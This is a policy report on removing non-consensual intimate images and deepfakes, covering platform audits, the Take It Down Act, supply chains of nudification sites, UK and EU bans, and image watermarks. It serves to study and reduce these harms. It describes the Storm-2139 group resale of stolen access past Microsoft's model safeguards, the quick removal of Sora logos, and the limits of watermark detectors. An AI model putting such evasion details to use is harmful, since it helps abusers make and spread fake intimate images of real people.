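X's nudity policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of the first person to post an intimate picture without consent, but X faced no penalty for ignoring the policy. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American platforms from most civil claims over what their users post, whether or not the platform acts on a report. By contrast, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection under the DMCA, and the copyright owner can then sue it for infringement.

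The copyright reports may also have fared better because they contained more information, since X had rejected a shorter version in a trial run and asked for details. X also allows consensual adult nudity, so its moderators have to judge consent, which may be harder than judging ownership. But X accepted an ownership claim from a woman who did not exist, which suggests that it did not check ownership carefully. It also replied to an incomplete copyright notice, while none of the 25 nudity reports got a reply within three weeks.

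In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Hindi (2026) reports that Li, the lead author, told the university's news service that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". The audit supports this for X in 2024, but the group's later interviews show that other companies have sometimes acted quickly without a legal duty.

Copyright is also a poor tool for victims. It belongs to whoever took the photograph, so it does not help someone whose former partner took it. Its use against a deepfake that somebody else generated is doubtful. When someone files a copyright complaint, X also gives their full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Law of One's Own* that the DMCA is ineffective for intimate pictures because Congress designed it to protect copyright holders.

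### What victims go through

In 2025, some of the same researchers interviewed 13 American adults about trying to get intimate pictures of themselves taken down, mostly genuine photographs rather than deepfakes (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025, *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*). Two were still reporting the pictures. Ten others said how long it took before they could stop, though stopping did not always mean that every copy was gone. Three of the ten finished within a day, two of them in cases involving Facebook, and the other seven took between several months and three years.

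The most common complaint was that sites replied too late or not at all. One woman's photograph stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then people had copied it to other sites. She could not understand why Tumblr left it up while deciding whether to remove it. This seems to be normal practice. *Mapping the Burden* (2026), from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, also found that the dominant platforms keep reported pictures visible during the review.

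Reporting also burdens victims. They have to look for the pictures, sometimes by scrolling through pages of other people's images, and then learn a new procedure for every site. One participant got 10 or 15 friends to report an impersonator on Instagram and filed a report every day, and Instagram disabled the account for three days. Discord moderators locked another participant out for several days after she reported an abuser, saying her own activity was unsafe.

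The thirteen interviews help show where the process breaks down, but they can't show how often it fails people. The researchers deliberately recruited people with long experience of reporting, some of them through an advocacy group, and left out those who gave up before filing anything.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, has two main parts, and the criminal part applies to users. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explains in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that it prohibits knowingly and intentionally disclosing intimate pictures of people without their consent, whether the pictures are real or AI-made and whether they show adults or children. Making a deepfake without showing it to anyone is not disclosure. Pictures of people in bikinis or underwear technically fall outside the definition of an intimate picture, so the Act probably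 does not cover many of those Grok posted in January 2026.

The other part applies to platforms and took effect on 19 May 2026. It covers public services that mainly host what users post, including sites devoted to intimate pictures shared without consent. The FTC's guidance also mentions messaging and gaming services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. Internet providers and email services are exempt, as are sites where users' posts are incidental, such as news sites with comment sections.

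The new duty resembles the copyright procedure, but they differ in ways that could affect how well it works.

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down Act request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or an agent |
| Deadline for removal | "Promptly" | 48 hours |
| Other copies | X removed only the post reported | Reasonable efforts to remove identical copies |
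| If the site ignores it | The owner can sue | The FTC can seek penalties |
| If the user who posted it objects | A formal way to contest the notice | The Act requires none |

A request must include a signature, enough information to find the picture and a good-faith statement, according to the National Law Review. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each of the 25 nudity reports that X ignored in 2024 had counted as one violation, the company could have faced penalties of up to about $1.3 million.

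The most important difference may be who enforces the duty. Copyright notices have force because film studios and record companies have the money and the incentive to sue platforms. A victim under the Take It Down Act cannot sue a platform for missing the deadline and can only complain to the FTC, which has to choose which cases to pursue. The audit is therefore good evidence that a legal duty can make a company act, but it can't show that the Take It Down Act will.

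### Enforcement since May 2026

The only published test of compliance so far checked whether platforms had reporting forms, not whether they removed images. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 and found some way to report a deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. The App Store let users report an app for pornography but had no form for deepfakes. Bluesky put deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account to report them, while X had added an option that named the Act.

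Nobody appears to have repeated the Michigan audit. Repeating it would be useful because X now has a form tied to a legal duty, and the 2024 result of no removals out of 25 provides a baseline on the same site. Victims also have to find the forms, and advertisements for paid removal services can push the official ones down the search results, according to a Cornell Tech student's review cited by Indicator.

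The FTC wrote to about a dozen large companies before the deadline to remind them of their duties, and opened a complaints website when enforcement began. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, advises victims to complain there if 48 hours pass without a removal or a response. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell nudification tools, telling them that they appeared to have no process for removing pictures from their own platforms. A company could comply by adding one and keep selling the tool.

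The FTC does not seem to have sued any platform under the Act as of early December 2026. Advocates told Axios that strong implementation would require taking companies to court (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026).

Prosecutors have done more with the Act's criminal provisions. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* describes the domain seizures of 2026 as the first under the Act. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first person sentenced under the Act received 15 years in prison in September. His crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who only posted a deepfake would get.

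Removal figures are harder to find because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish any. Pfefferkorn asked them to report by the end of 2026 how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how many pictures they later restore. She expects companies to publish their average removal time only if it is under 48 hours, so voluntary figures would come mostly from the faster platforms.

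### Pictures removed by mistake

The main objection to the Act is that it encourages platforms to remove too much. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (WilmerHale, 2026) explains that a platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request but has legal protection if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. The Act does not penalise people who file false requests. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will remove almost anything, which Pfefferkorn calls "shoot first, ask questions never" in her interview with Indicator. She worries most about false requests against trans people, sex workers who post pictures of themselves, and political critics. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself. Pfefferkorn also expects companies close to his administration, particularly X, to face fewer consequences than others.

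Such an overreaction has happened before. In 2018 Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking, together called SESTA-FOSTA, and Tumblr responded by removing all nudity, including pictures that people had posted of themselves. The ban also took down photographs of one of the women in the Michigan interviews, who had been trying for years to get Tumblr to remove them. But she also lost a place to share consensual pictures, and she later told the researchers that sharing such pictures again was a sign that she had recovered.

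Supporters of fast removal can reply that leaving an intimate image up does more harm than wrongly removing a lawful one, because a lawful picture can be restored but nobody can recall the copies strangers make of an intimate one while moderators consider it. Platforms already use similar procedures for copyright, child abuse images and terrorist material. Pfefferkorn accepts that the removal duty could do a lot of good, and Li supports legal pressure but warns of collateral damage.

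The reply is a reason to remove a picture at once, but not to deny the person who posted it an appeal. Congress could require platforms to hide a reported picture immediately and let the poster contest the decision afterwards, with a penalty for knowingly false requests. Nobody has published a count of wrongful removals under the Act, so it is unclear how common they are.

### Fingerprints of known images

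Removing a picture does not stop someone from posting it again. In the 2024 tests, when X removed one copy after a copyright report, it left up an identical one, even on the same account. Hash matching deals with this by turning a picture into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and checking new uploads against a list of hashes.

An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so sites use perceptual hashes, which depend on how the picture looks. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than its neighbour. With 64 such comparisons, the hash is a string of 64 ones and zeros. Resizing the picture changes few of them. The site counts the positions where two hashes differ and treats the pictures as the same if the count is below a threshold. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as in the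 voice blocklists.

StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, helps adults get intimate images of themselves blocked without handing over the pictures. The victim's own device calculates a fingerprint of the image, and StopNCII shares only that with participating companies, which can then block matching uploads. Facebook's earlier emergency tool, described in *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019), asked people to send the company the photograph itself, which is hard to do for someone afraid of it spreading.

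The method suits a private photograph that the victim already has, since she can submit it before anyone posts it. It is much weaker against deepfakes. She usually does not have the file until it is online, so the fingerprint can block later copies but not the first. The person who made it can also generate a new picture, with a new fingerprint, faster than she can report the old one. Li and colleagues point out that edited versions of a known picture can get past the matching too. The Act requires platforms only to make "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, and it doesn't define that phrase.

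### Search results

A victim can also ask a search engine to stop listing a page, which is called delisting. The picture stays on the site but no longer appears in searches for her name. Pfefferkorn has found that victims fear that anyone who looks them up, such as an employer or a new partner, will see the pictures. Delisting is most useful when the site refuses to remove the picture.

One of the Michigan participants described this part of the process as a "never ending cycle". Someone had stolen the participant's photographs and posted them on sites devoted to such material. Each time Google removed the links, the sites' operators noticed and uploaded the pictures again, so the participant had to file a new request about every two or three days, between four and six times in all. Each request meant finding the pictures again, taking screenshots and sending them to Google. The participant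 asked why Google listed these sites at all. Dropping a whole site, or ranking it far lower, would save victims from reporting each page, though it could also hide lawful material on mixed sites.

To show how well delisting works, a search company would have to publish how often people searching for victims' names saw such pictures before and after a change, since only the company has those records. A percentage reduction would mean little unless the company also disclosed which searches it counted and how many of these pictures people saw before the change.

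### How much a quick removal prevents

Attention to online posts usually peaks early. Li and colleagues cite research that puts the peak within 30 hours, so a site that takes the full 48 hours may remove an image after most of its viewers have seen it. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture gets half of its eventual views in the first 24 hours, and half of the remainder in each 24 hours after that. The table gives the share of views that a removal would prevent.

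| Time from report to removal | Victim reports at once | Victim reports after three days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours, the average for copyright reports in the audit | 56% | 7% |
| 48 hours, the limit in the Take It Down Act | 25% | 3% |
| Three weeks | Almost none | Almost none |

In this example, a three-day delay in discovering the picture does more harm than a two-day delay in removing it. Finding pictures early, or hiding them as soon as someone reports them, would therefore help more than shortening the deadline. But pictures that people find by searching for a name can keep attracting views for years, so removing one late still prevents most of the harm.

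Removing an image from one site does not affect the tool that made it or other sites. Posts on three deepfake sites rose after the House passed the Act, although the count stopped before the platform duties began. The person who requested the image can also request another, and on X a single reply can be enough to get one from Grok. In the audit, X at least temporarily suspended every account reported in a copyright notice, but the Act requires platforms to remove only the image and lets them decide what to do about the account.

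## Cutting off the suppliers of nudification services

Commercial nudification sites and apps will alter a photograph of anyone, and taking down one picture does not affect the service that made it. These services buy nearly everything they need from other companies, including hosting, sign-in, payments and advertising. Since 2024, prosecutors, campaigners and governments have tried to make those companies stop supplying them. Some suppliers have acted, but hardly anyone measured how much people used the services before and after.

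### What a service sells and what it buys

Customers of nudification services upload a photograph, choose what should happen to the person in it and get a result within minutes. Gibson and colleagues examined 20 websites that charge for nudification, in what Cui and colleagues describe as the first systematic audit of such services. The sites' features ranged from undressing a person to showing them in sexual positions.

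A wider survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, found 181 websites in March 2026 that would turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video (*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem*, 2026). Some openly advertise undressing, and others are face-swap tools or photo editors without adequate safeguards. A typical site gives away one to five pictures, then charges 10 to 50 cents each or $9.99 to $19.99 a month. Some services already charged $9.99 a month in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The sites that replaced DeepNude in 2019 charged $1 a picture, so the price of a single picture has at least halved.

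The operator also needs a model. ISD found that these tools typically run on downloadable ones such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, which nobody can take back. The alternative is to pay for an API, which gives access to a model over the internet and which the seller can switch off. Most of the other things a site needs come from companies that could refuse to serve it:

| What the site needs | Supplier | Sites using it | Counted by |
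|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 104 of 181 | ISD |
| Hosting for its pages | Vercel | 28 of 181 | ISD |
| A domain name | Namecheap | 65 of 181 | ISD |
| Sign-in | Google | 53 of 85 | Lakatos and Mantzarlis |
| Card payments | Square, Stripe, PayPal | 39, 25 and 20 of 181 show the name | ISD |

The sign-in figure comes from an earlier audit of 85 sites, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos and Mantzarlis, 2025). ISD found no evidence that the mainstream suppliers knew what they were supporting, and it did not check whether the payment names on the sites led to working accounts.

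ISD concludes that a few companies could disrupt a large part of this market by changing their policies. It adds that the companies would have to act together and persistently, because operators can quickly move to other suppliers. There also seem to be far fewer operators than sites. When ISD looked closely at 28 of the sites, it found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator.

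### Visits since 2023

The most useful figures for judging these measures are analytics companies' estimates of visits to the sites, but no single set covers the whole period.

| Period | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Unique visitors to 34 services, counted by the research company Graphika | Over 24 million |
| October 2025 | Visits to ten leading sites, counted by Indicator | Over 10 million |
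| December 2025 – February 2026 | Visits to the ten busiest of ISD's 181 sites | About 54 million a month |
| December 2025 – March 2026 | Unique visitors to all 181 sites | Over 40 million a month |
| October 2026 | Visits to ten leading sites, counted by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation | Over 38 million |

The fall from 54 million to 38 million visits is probably not real, because ISD's ten sites may include general photo editors, which attract people who have no interest in nudification. The two October figures are more comparable, since Indicator worked on both analyses, and they suggest that visits nearly quadrupled in a year. But the ten sites may differ between the two analyses, and one popular new site could account for much of the rise.

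Before that, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, visits to the ten sites it covers rose by only 4% in the six months to October 2025. One site had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If that site was one of the ten, the other nine together lost roughly 600,000 visits, or about 7%. Some sites were therefore probably losing customers while the total barely changed, as one would expect if people switch between them.

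A flat total could also mean that pressure on suppliers held back growth. There is no control group to test this, because every site in the market faced the same publicity.

### App stores

Apple and Google prohibit apps that make nude images of people without their consent. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) looked in both stores for apps aimed specifically at nudification, found none, and concluded that the stores had apparently banned them successfully. Two months later the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women.

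Both findings can be right, because Offlimits looked for apps sold for nudification, while the Tech Transparency Project counted apps capable of it. The Project's best-known figures, 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, are worldwide totals for those apps, and many people who downloaded a face-swap or photo-editing app presumably never used it to undress anybody.

Both stores deleted most of the apps after the Project published its count. ISD then searched both stores twice using the same common terms. It still found numerous nudification apps in March 2026 but none in June.

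That is the clearest before-and-after result for any supplier, though it measures search results rather than what people can still do. Apps that don't describe themselves as nudification tools could still be available, and ISD saw people in online communities recommending ordinary photo editors and face-swap apps for nudification. The removals still make these apps harder to find for someone who types an obvious word into an app store, such as a teenager who has heard about them at school.

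### Adverts and search results

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on adverts for nudification tools. It also blocked searches for terms such as "nudify" and sued one company that had advertised such tools on its platforms, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

The adverts continued, and by late 2025 Indicator had found more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms that year. At least 9,156 had run since 10 September, which is about 37% of the total in less than a third of the year. The split depends on how thoroughly Indicator searched in each period, but it shows no sign of a fall after June. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* then counted at least 4,431 more from 4 December onwards, for 13 websites and six apps. Some led to services that never delivered the promised pictures, so a count of adverts overstates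 the supply of working tools.

Even a complete ban on adverts would directly remove only a small part of the traffic. ISD broke down the 161 million visits that the ten busiest sites in its study received between December 2025 and February 2026. Display adverts brought 2.7% and social networks 3.6%, much of it from ordinary posts and videos rather than paid adverts. More than half were direct, meaning roughly that people typed or had saved the address. Adverts probably matter more than their share suggests, since a customer who first arrives through one may come back directly. No published data show how many do.

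The sites also pay individuals to promote them. One claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions, at up to 40% of the revenue each promoter brought in. If that is true, those promoters brought in at least $6.5 million.

Search engines account for a quarter of visits, which makes them a bigger target than adverts. Google said in 2023 that it was removing adverts for these tools that broke its rules, but the ordinary results kept listing them. 404 Media describes a study in which three common search terms each led to such a tool within the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing. ISD found links on the first page of all three search engines in 2026. (It also asked six chatbots for a list of these tools, and all six refused.)

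Search results also lead to what Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, call gateway sites. These pages show a particular person's name, with a biography or portrait, beside a link to a nudification tool. The team searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 of them on gateway pages. A ban on the tools alone would not cover these pages, and the team wants EU law to cover them too.

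### Suing operators, refusing payments

In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. By February 2026 the number had risen to 22 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Unlike a supplier's refusal, a lawsuit can make an operator liable wherever its next site is hosted, but someone has to find the operator first. ISD found hidden registration details on 80% of the 181 domains it examined, and one of the busiest sites had companies in England and Belize, with terms of service under Estonian law.

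To find out whether the suit worked, a researcher would need monthly visit counts for the 16 sites, starting before August 2024, and for similar sites that nobody sued. Totals for the whole market can't show this, because customers of a site that closed could have moved to one that stayed open.

Payment companies look like the strongest point of pressure, since nudification services exist to make money. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate by Lakatos and Mantzarlis that the trade is worth more than $36 million. Payment companies forced Civitai to change its rules within weeks, but Civitai had a reputation and a lot of harmless business to protect. A nudification site has much less to lose by taking payment some other way, and some already do. ISD found that what looked like ordinary card payments often went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, where a bank or card company may not recognise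 the seller. At least four of the 28 sites it examined closely accepted Telegram Stars, a currency used inside the messaging app Telegram that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores.

Refusing payments would also do little at first to protect someone whose classmate wants a single fake nude. When researchers tested ten of the most popular sites in late 2026, six produced a fully nude version of a woman's photograph for free. Refusing payments would stop the free pictures by bankrupting the operator who pays for them, which could take months.

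Removing sign-in would be a smaller obstacle, but it is easy to do because one company dominates the service. Google's sign-in was available on 53 of the 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined (62%), and on six of the ten that Indicator checked in late 2025. The samples differ and the second is tiny, but they show no sign that Google had withdrawn it from the market as a whole. Without it, customers would mostly just have to spend a minute registering with an email address, though some might also wonder whether the site is safe.

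### Storm-2139 and stolen access

Operators who use an API depend on a supplier that can see their requests and close their account. Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the best test of that control because the group tried hard to get around it. Its members used Microsoft customers' stolen credentials to access image models that Microsoft hosted, then resold the access. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

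Microsoft sued in December 2024. It cut off the stolen access, took over a website the group relied on and said it had strengthened its safeguards, but gave no details. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's announcements did not include counts of abusive images from before or after it acted, so the effect on misuse of its own tool is unknown. The group needed stolen credentials, which suggests that Microsoft's ordinary account checks were an obstacle to abuse. Once Microsoft noticed the theft, it could shut out everyone who had bought that access at once, which no one could have done with copies of Stable Diffusion. But the filters on requests and images did not stop the group while it had access, and its customers could get a similar service, with no theft involved, from the two companies that Wang and colleagues found selling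 access to thousands of harmful models.

The case is less informative about nudification websites, since most of them seem to run downloadable models. API restrictions affect these sites mainly by denying them the best models, which may keep their pictures less convincing, though nobody has measured this effect either.

### The British and European bans

Both Britain and the European Union now ban nudification tools. The British offence came first, on 29 June 2026, when section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect. It covers making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that a reasonable person would consider to be for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Taking all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use is a defence. Directors and managers can be guilty along with their company if they consented to the offence.

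A company that unknowingly hosts a nudification tool for a customer commits no offence if it promptly removes the tool or blocks access once it knows. Reporting a tool to its hosting company therefore puts the company at legal risk if it does not act, much as a copyright notice does. The Home Office did not publish its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October.

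ISD unintentionally provided a baseline for measuring the offence's effect. On 1 April 2026, three months before the offence took effect, 163 of the 181 sites ISD examined seemed to be accessible from Britain. Someone could repeat that check in an afternoon, but no one seems to have published a repeat. A repeat should also test the tools themselves, because an operator might respond to the law by adding safeguards instead of blocking British visitors.

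The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. Providers may still sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such use (European Parliament, *AI Act* announcement). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

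Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that most of the biggest sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. Only one of the ten leading sites appeared to be gone, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). It operated under the law of Estonia, an EU member, which may be why its operator took the ban more seriously than the others did. The researchers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site, and eight of the ten removed at least some of her clothes. The only safeguard they found was a checkbox for users to confirm consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), a summary of Wired's report.

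One day is too soon to call the ban a failure, but companies had known the deadline since June and nine of the ten ignored it. Enforcement had barely started. The Commission had sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about what they were doing to stop the spread of these tools, and its consultation on guidelines for the ban runs until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). Austria had yet to name an authority to enforce the ban, according to the Austrian Greens (Grüne, 2026).

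Each ban also reaches only part of the market. In October 2026, about 16% of visits to the ten leading sites came from the EU (just over six million of 38 million). Britain accounted for about 2% of visits to ISD's ten sites (3.1 million of 161 million). In the net reduction formula, a ban that worked perfectly but only within the EU would have an s of about 0.16 for the ten leading sites. It could do better if Google, Apple or Cloudflare responded by refusing to serve the sites anywhere, which is a good reason to aim enforcement at suppliers.

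Banning an app also leaves its underlying model available, according to The Next Web. It cites a report by AI Forensics on Spaces, small applications that people run on Hugging Face. Only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their own output, and AI Forensics says people use some of them to make nonconsensual sexual images. A Space may have no brand, price or advert for a regulator to notice.

### Are customers easier to deter than forum users?

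Commercial services exist because most people who want a fake nude can't run an image model at home. If so, closing the services should stop many of their customers for good, whereas closing a forum mostly inconveniences people who already have the software. Kamachee and colleagues, whose argument about friction supports this conclusion, note that nudification applications let people without technical skill make such images in minutes.

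Some evidence supports this. ISD found that posts on X led mainly to commercial services, while 4chan users directed one another to guides and downloadable software, so the two groups seem to use different tools. People who depend on others to make the pictures often go without, as on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied. After X restricted Grok, posts asking it to change a woman's appearance fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, out of a five-month total of more than 428,000. Casual users seem to have given up, though the craze was fading anyway. ISD published visits to nudification sites only as a three-month total, so it's unclear from its figures whether some of Grok's users went there instead.

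Customers may also face more legal risk. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. A customer who signs in with a Google account and pays by card is easier to identify than an anonymous poster.

But a lack of skill only stops people who have to switch from a website to software at home. Moving to another website takes no skill, and with 181 sites to choose from, a customer who loses one can find another in a search. Telegram users can also switch easily. ISD found at least 36 bots there that make these pictures in a chat, and their descriptions often tell users where to go if Telegram removes the bot. A 2024 Wired investigation found that new bots quickly replaced deleted ones. Even if the bots' customers are unskilled, d is probably close to 1 for them as long as replacements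 are this easy to find.

The value of d therefore depends on how much of the market closes at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a closed site's customers would switch to another site if they could easily find one, but only 20% would learn to run a model at home if they couldn't. Closing one site would then prevent 10% of its misuse, while closing all of them would prevent 80%. Every measure so far has been like closing one site, except perhaps the app store removals, which took down nearly every app that a simple search would find.

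Those removals happened sometime between March and June 2026, and the websites stayed open throughout. If unskilled customers are easy to deter, visits to the websites should have risen by much less than use of the deleted apps fell. Apple and Google know how many people used the apps each month, and the analytics companies have monthly figures for the websites, but nobody has yet compared the two sets of figures.

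## Watermarks and labels on AI images, video and voices

Unlike a filter, a watermark can help only after someone has made a fake. The European Union, California and China all now require some kind of marking. Marking can reduce harm only if the tool adds a mark, the mark is still there when the file reaches the public, someone checks for it, and viewers learn the result. Researchers have measured the first three conditions fairly well, and the results are poor.

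### Visible marks, signed metadata and hidden signals

A visible mark is a logo or caption that viewers can read without software, like the "fake" stamp on DeepNude's pictures. But it is the easiest kind of mark to find and remove.

Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose records are also known as Content Credentials. The tool records what made the file and when, adds a fingerprint of the contents and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the record or moved it to another file. However, the record is stored alongside the picture, not in it, and Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that software often strips such records by accident. A file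 with no record could therefore be a real photograph or a fake whose record was removed.

A hidden signal is a change to the pixels or sound that is too slight for people to notice. In Google's SynthID system for images, one neural network adds the signal to a finished picture, so it can be used with any generator, and another network checks for it. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. It also shares the technology with OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Apple and NVIDIA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). Meta's AudioSeal adds a similar signal to speech. Its detector checks a recording moment by moment, so it can pick out a synthetic sentence inside a genuine recording.

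A stronger hidden signal survives more editing but is more likely to spoil the picture, and a signal that carries more information is harder to keep both faint and durable. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, and aimed to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

### How a detector reads a 48-bit mark

Meta and the French institute Inria developed Stable Signature, a hidden mark for image models. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) retrained the last part of an image model, which turns the model's internal numbers into a picture. This took about a minute on one graphics processor. The retrained model hid the same signature, a string of 48 ones and zeros, in every picture it made. A separate program, the extractor, reads 48 bits from any picture it is given, and the detector counts how many of them match the signature.

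An unmarked picture also yields 48 bits, but they have nothing to do with the signature. Each one matches by chance half the time, so an ordinary photograph scores about 24. There are 2⁴⁸ possible strings of 48 bits, or about 281 trillion, and 87,825,941 of them match the signature in 41 or more places. The chance that an unmarked picture scores at least 41 is therefore

87,825,941 ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.00000031

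or about 3 in 10 million. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked uploads would wrongly flag about 31 of them. For comparison, Fernandez and colleagues cite the best method they knew for spotting AI images without a mark, which caught half of them while wrongly flagging about one real picture in 100. In 100 million real pictures, that is a million false alarms.

The threshold of 41 is a choice, and a stricter one misses more watermarked images. The last column below is illustrative and assumes that cropping, compression and similar changes have garbled one bit in ten at random.

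| Matches required | False alarms per 100 million unmarked pictures | Marked pictures caught after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 48 | About 35,800 | 99.9% |
| 41 of 48 | 31 | 90% |
| 44 of 48 | 0.08 | 47% |
| 47 of 48 | 0.00002 | 4% |

Detection also falls steeply as editing gets heavier. If editing garbles one bit in five instead of one in ten, a detector with a threshold of 41 catches only 23% of marked pictures.

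### How well marks survive ordinary editing

Fernandez and colleagues tested ten signatures, making 1,000 pictures with each. They set the detector to allow one false alarm in a billion, a threshold of 44 matches. It caught 99% of unedited pictures and 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their size. It caught 65% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression, which is roughly what happens to pictures when people share them.

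Gowal and colleagues compared a version of SynthID that Google offers to its partners with other published methods. SynthID did best on both picture quality and how well the watermark survived ordinary changes to the image, though Google's own researchers ran the comparison. They set every detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is reasonable for a comparison but would mean 100,000 false alarms in 100 million uploads. The paper does not show that Google uses that setting in its products.

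These results are for images and are a poor guide to voice fraud. A watermark in a cloned voice would have to survive the loss of audio detail on a phone line, and the phone company or the victim's phone would have to run the right detector during the call.

### When ordinary pictures are not like coin tosses

The figure of 31 false alarms depends on the bits from ordinary pictures behaving like independent, fair coin tosses. Fernandez and colleagues found that their extractor's raw bits were correlated and heavily biased, and they had to add a step to correct this.

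In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found another problem, which applies even when the arithmetic is right. The calculation gives the average false alarm rate over all the signatures a company might have drawn at random, but the company draws one and uses it for everything. If 90% of signatures never flag a real picture and the other 10% flag one real picture in ten, the average rate is 1%, but a company that drew one of the bad signatures would have a rate of 10%.

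The team tried 1,000 signatures, or keys, for each of several watermarks. They set the detectors to a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, but actual rates could exceed 40%. They illustrate this with Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages and Google's text watermark on Python code. They did not test SynthID for images. Web pages look much alike, so the extractor probably reads similar bits from most of them, and an unlucky signature will match those bits.

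Requiring 41 matches out of 48 is far stricter than a nominal rate of 1%, so it should not produce a rate of 40%. The same weakness could still push false alarms well above 31. Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold, which allows separately for the risk of drawing a bad signature. They found that, at a target of 1%, this reduces detection only slightly for most marks. But the same guarantee at one in a million would need an average rate of about one in 4 trillion, which with only 48 bits means 47 matches. As the table shows, such a detector would miss nearly every edited picture, though a longer signature would help.

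A company could also check its own signature by running the detector on many millions of pictures taken before the signature existed. This is sensible, but it works only if new pictures resemble the old ones. Dao and colleagues found that detectors calibrated on one collection of text failed on others, including later versions of the same collection.

False alarms matter most for important pictures. If a platform labels a genuine photograph of a massacre as AI-generated, the people responsible for the killings can dismiss it as a fake.

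### Sora 2 and its marks

OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 and a social app for it on 30 September 2025 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Sora 2 is a well-documented example of what happens to marks once files leave the tool that made them. It is not strictly a case of a safeguard added after launch, because OpenAI marked the videos from the first day and there is no unmarked period to compare.

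Each video had a visible Sora logo and hidden Content Credentials. Within a week of the release, tutorials on removing the logo had appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025). A free online tool removed the logo from a video in about four minutes in a test described in *OpenAI's Sora*, a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to the forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month plan could download videos without the logo.

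The same post reports finding no Content Credentials in downloaded videos that did have the logo. In a test that appears to date from January 2026, described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a journalist found that the app's own download button kept the credentials, but another ordinary way of saving the same video lost them. OpenAI may have fixed the download button between the two tests, or the two people may have saved their videos differently. Either way, someone could lose the credentials by accident.

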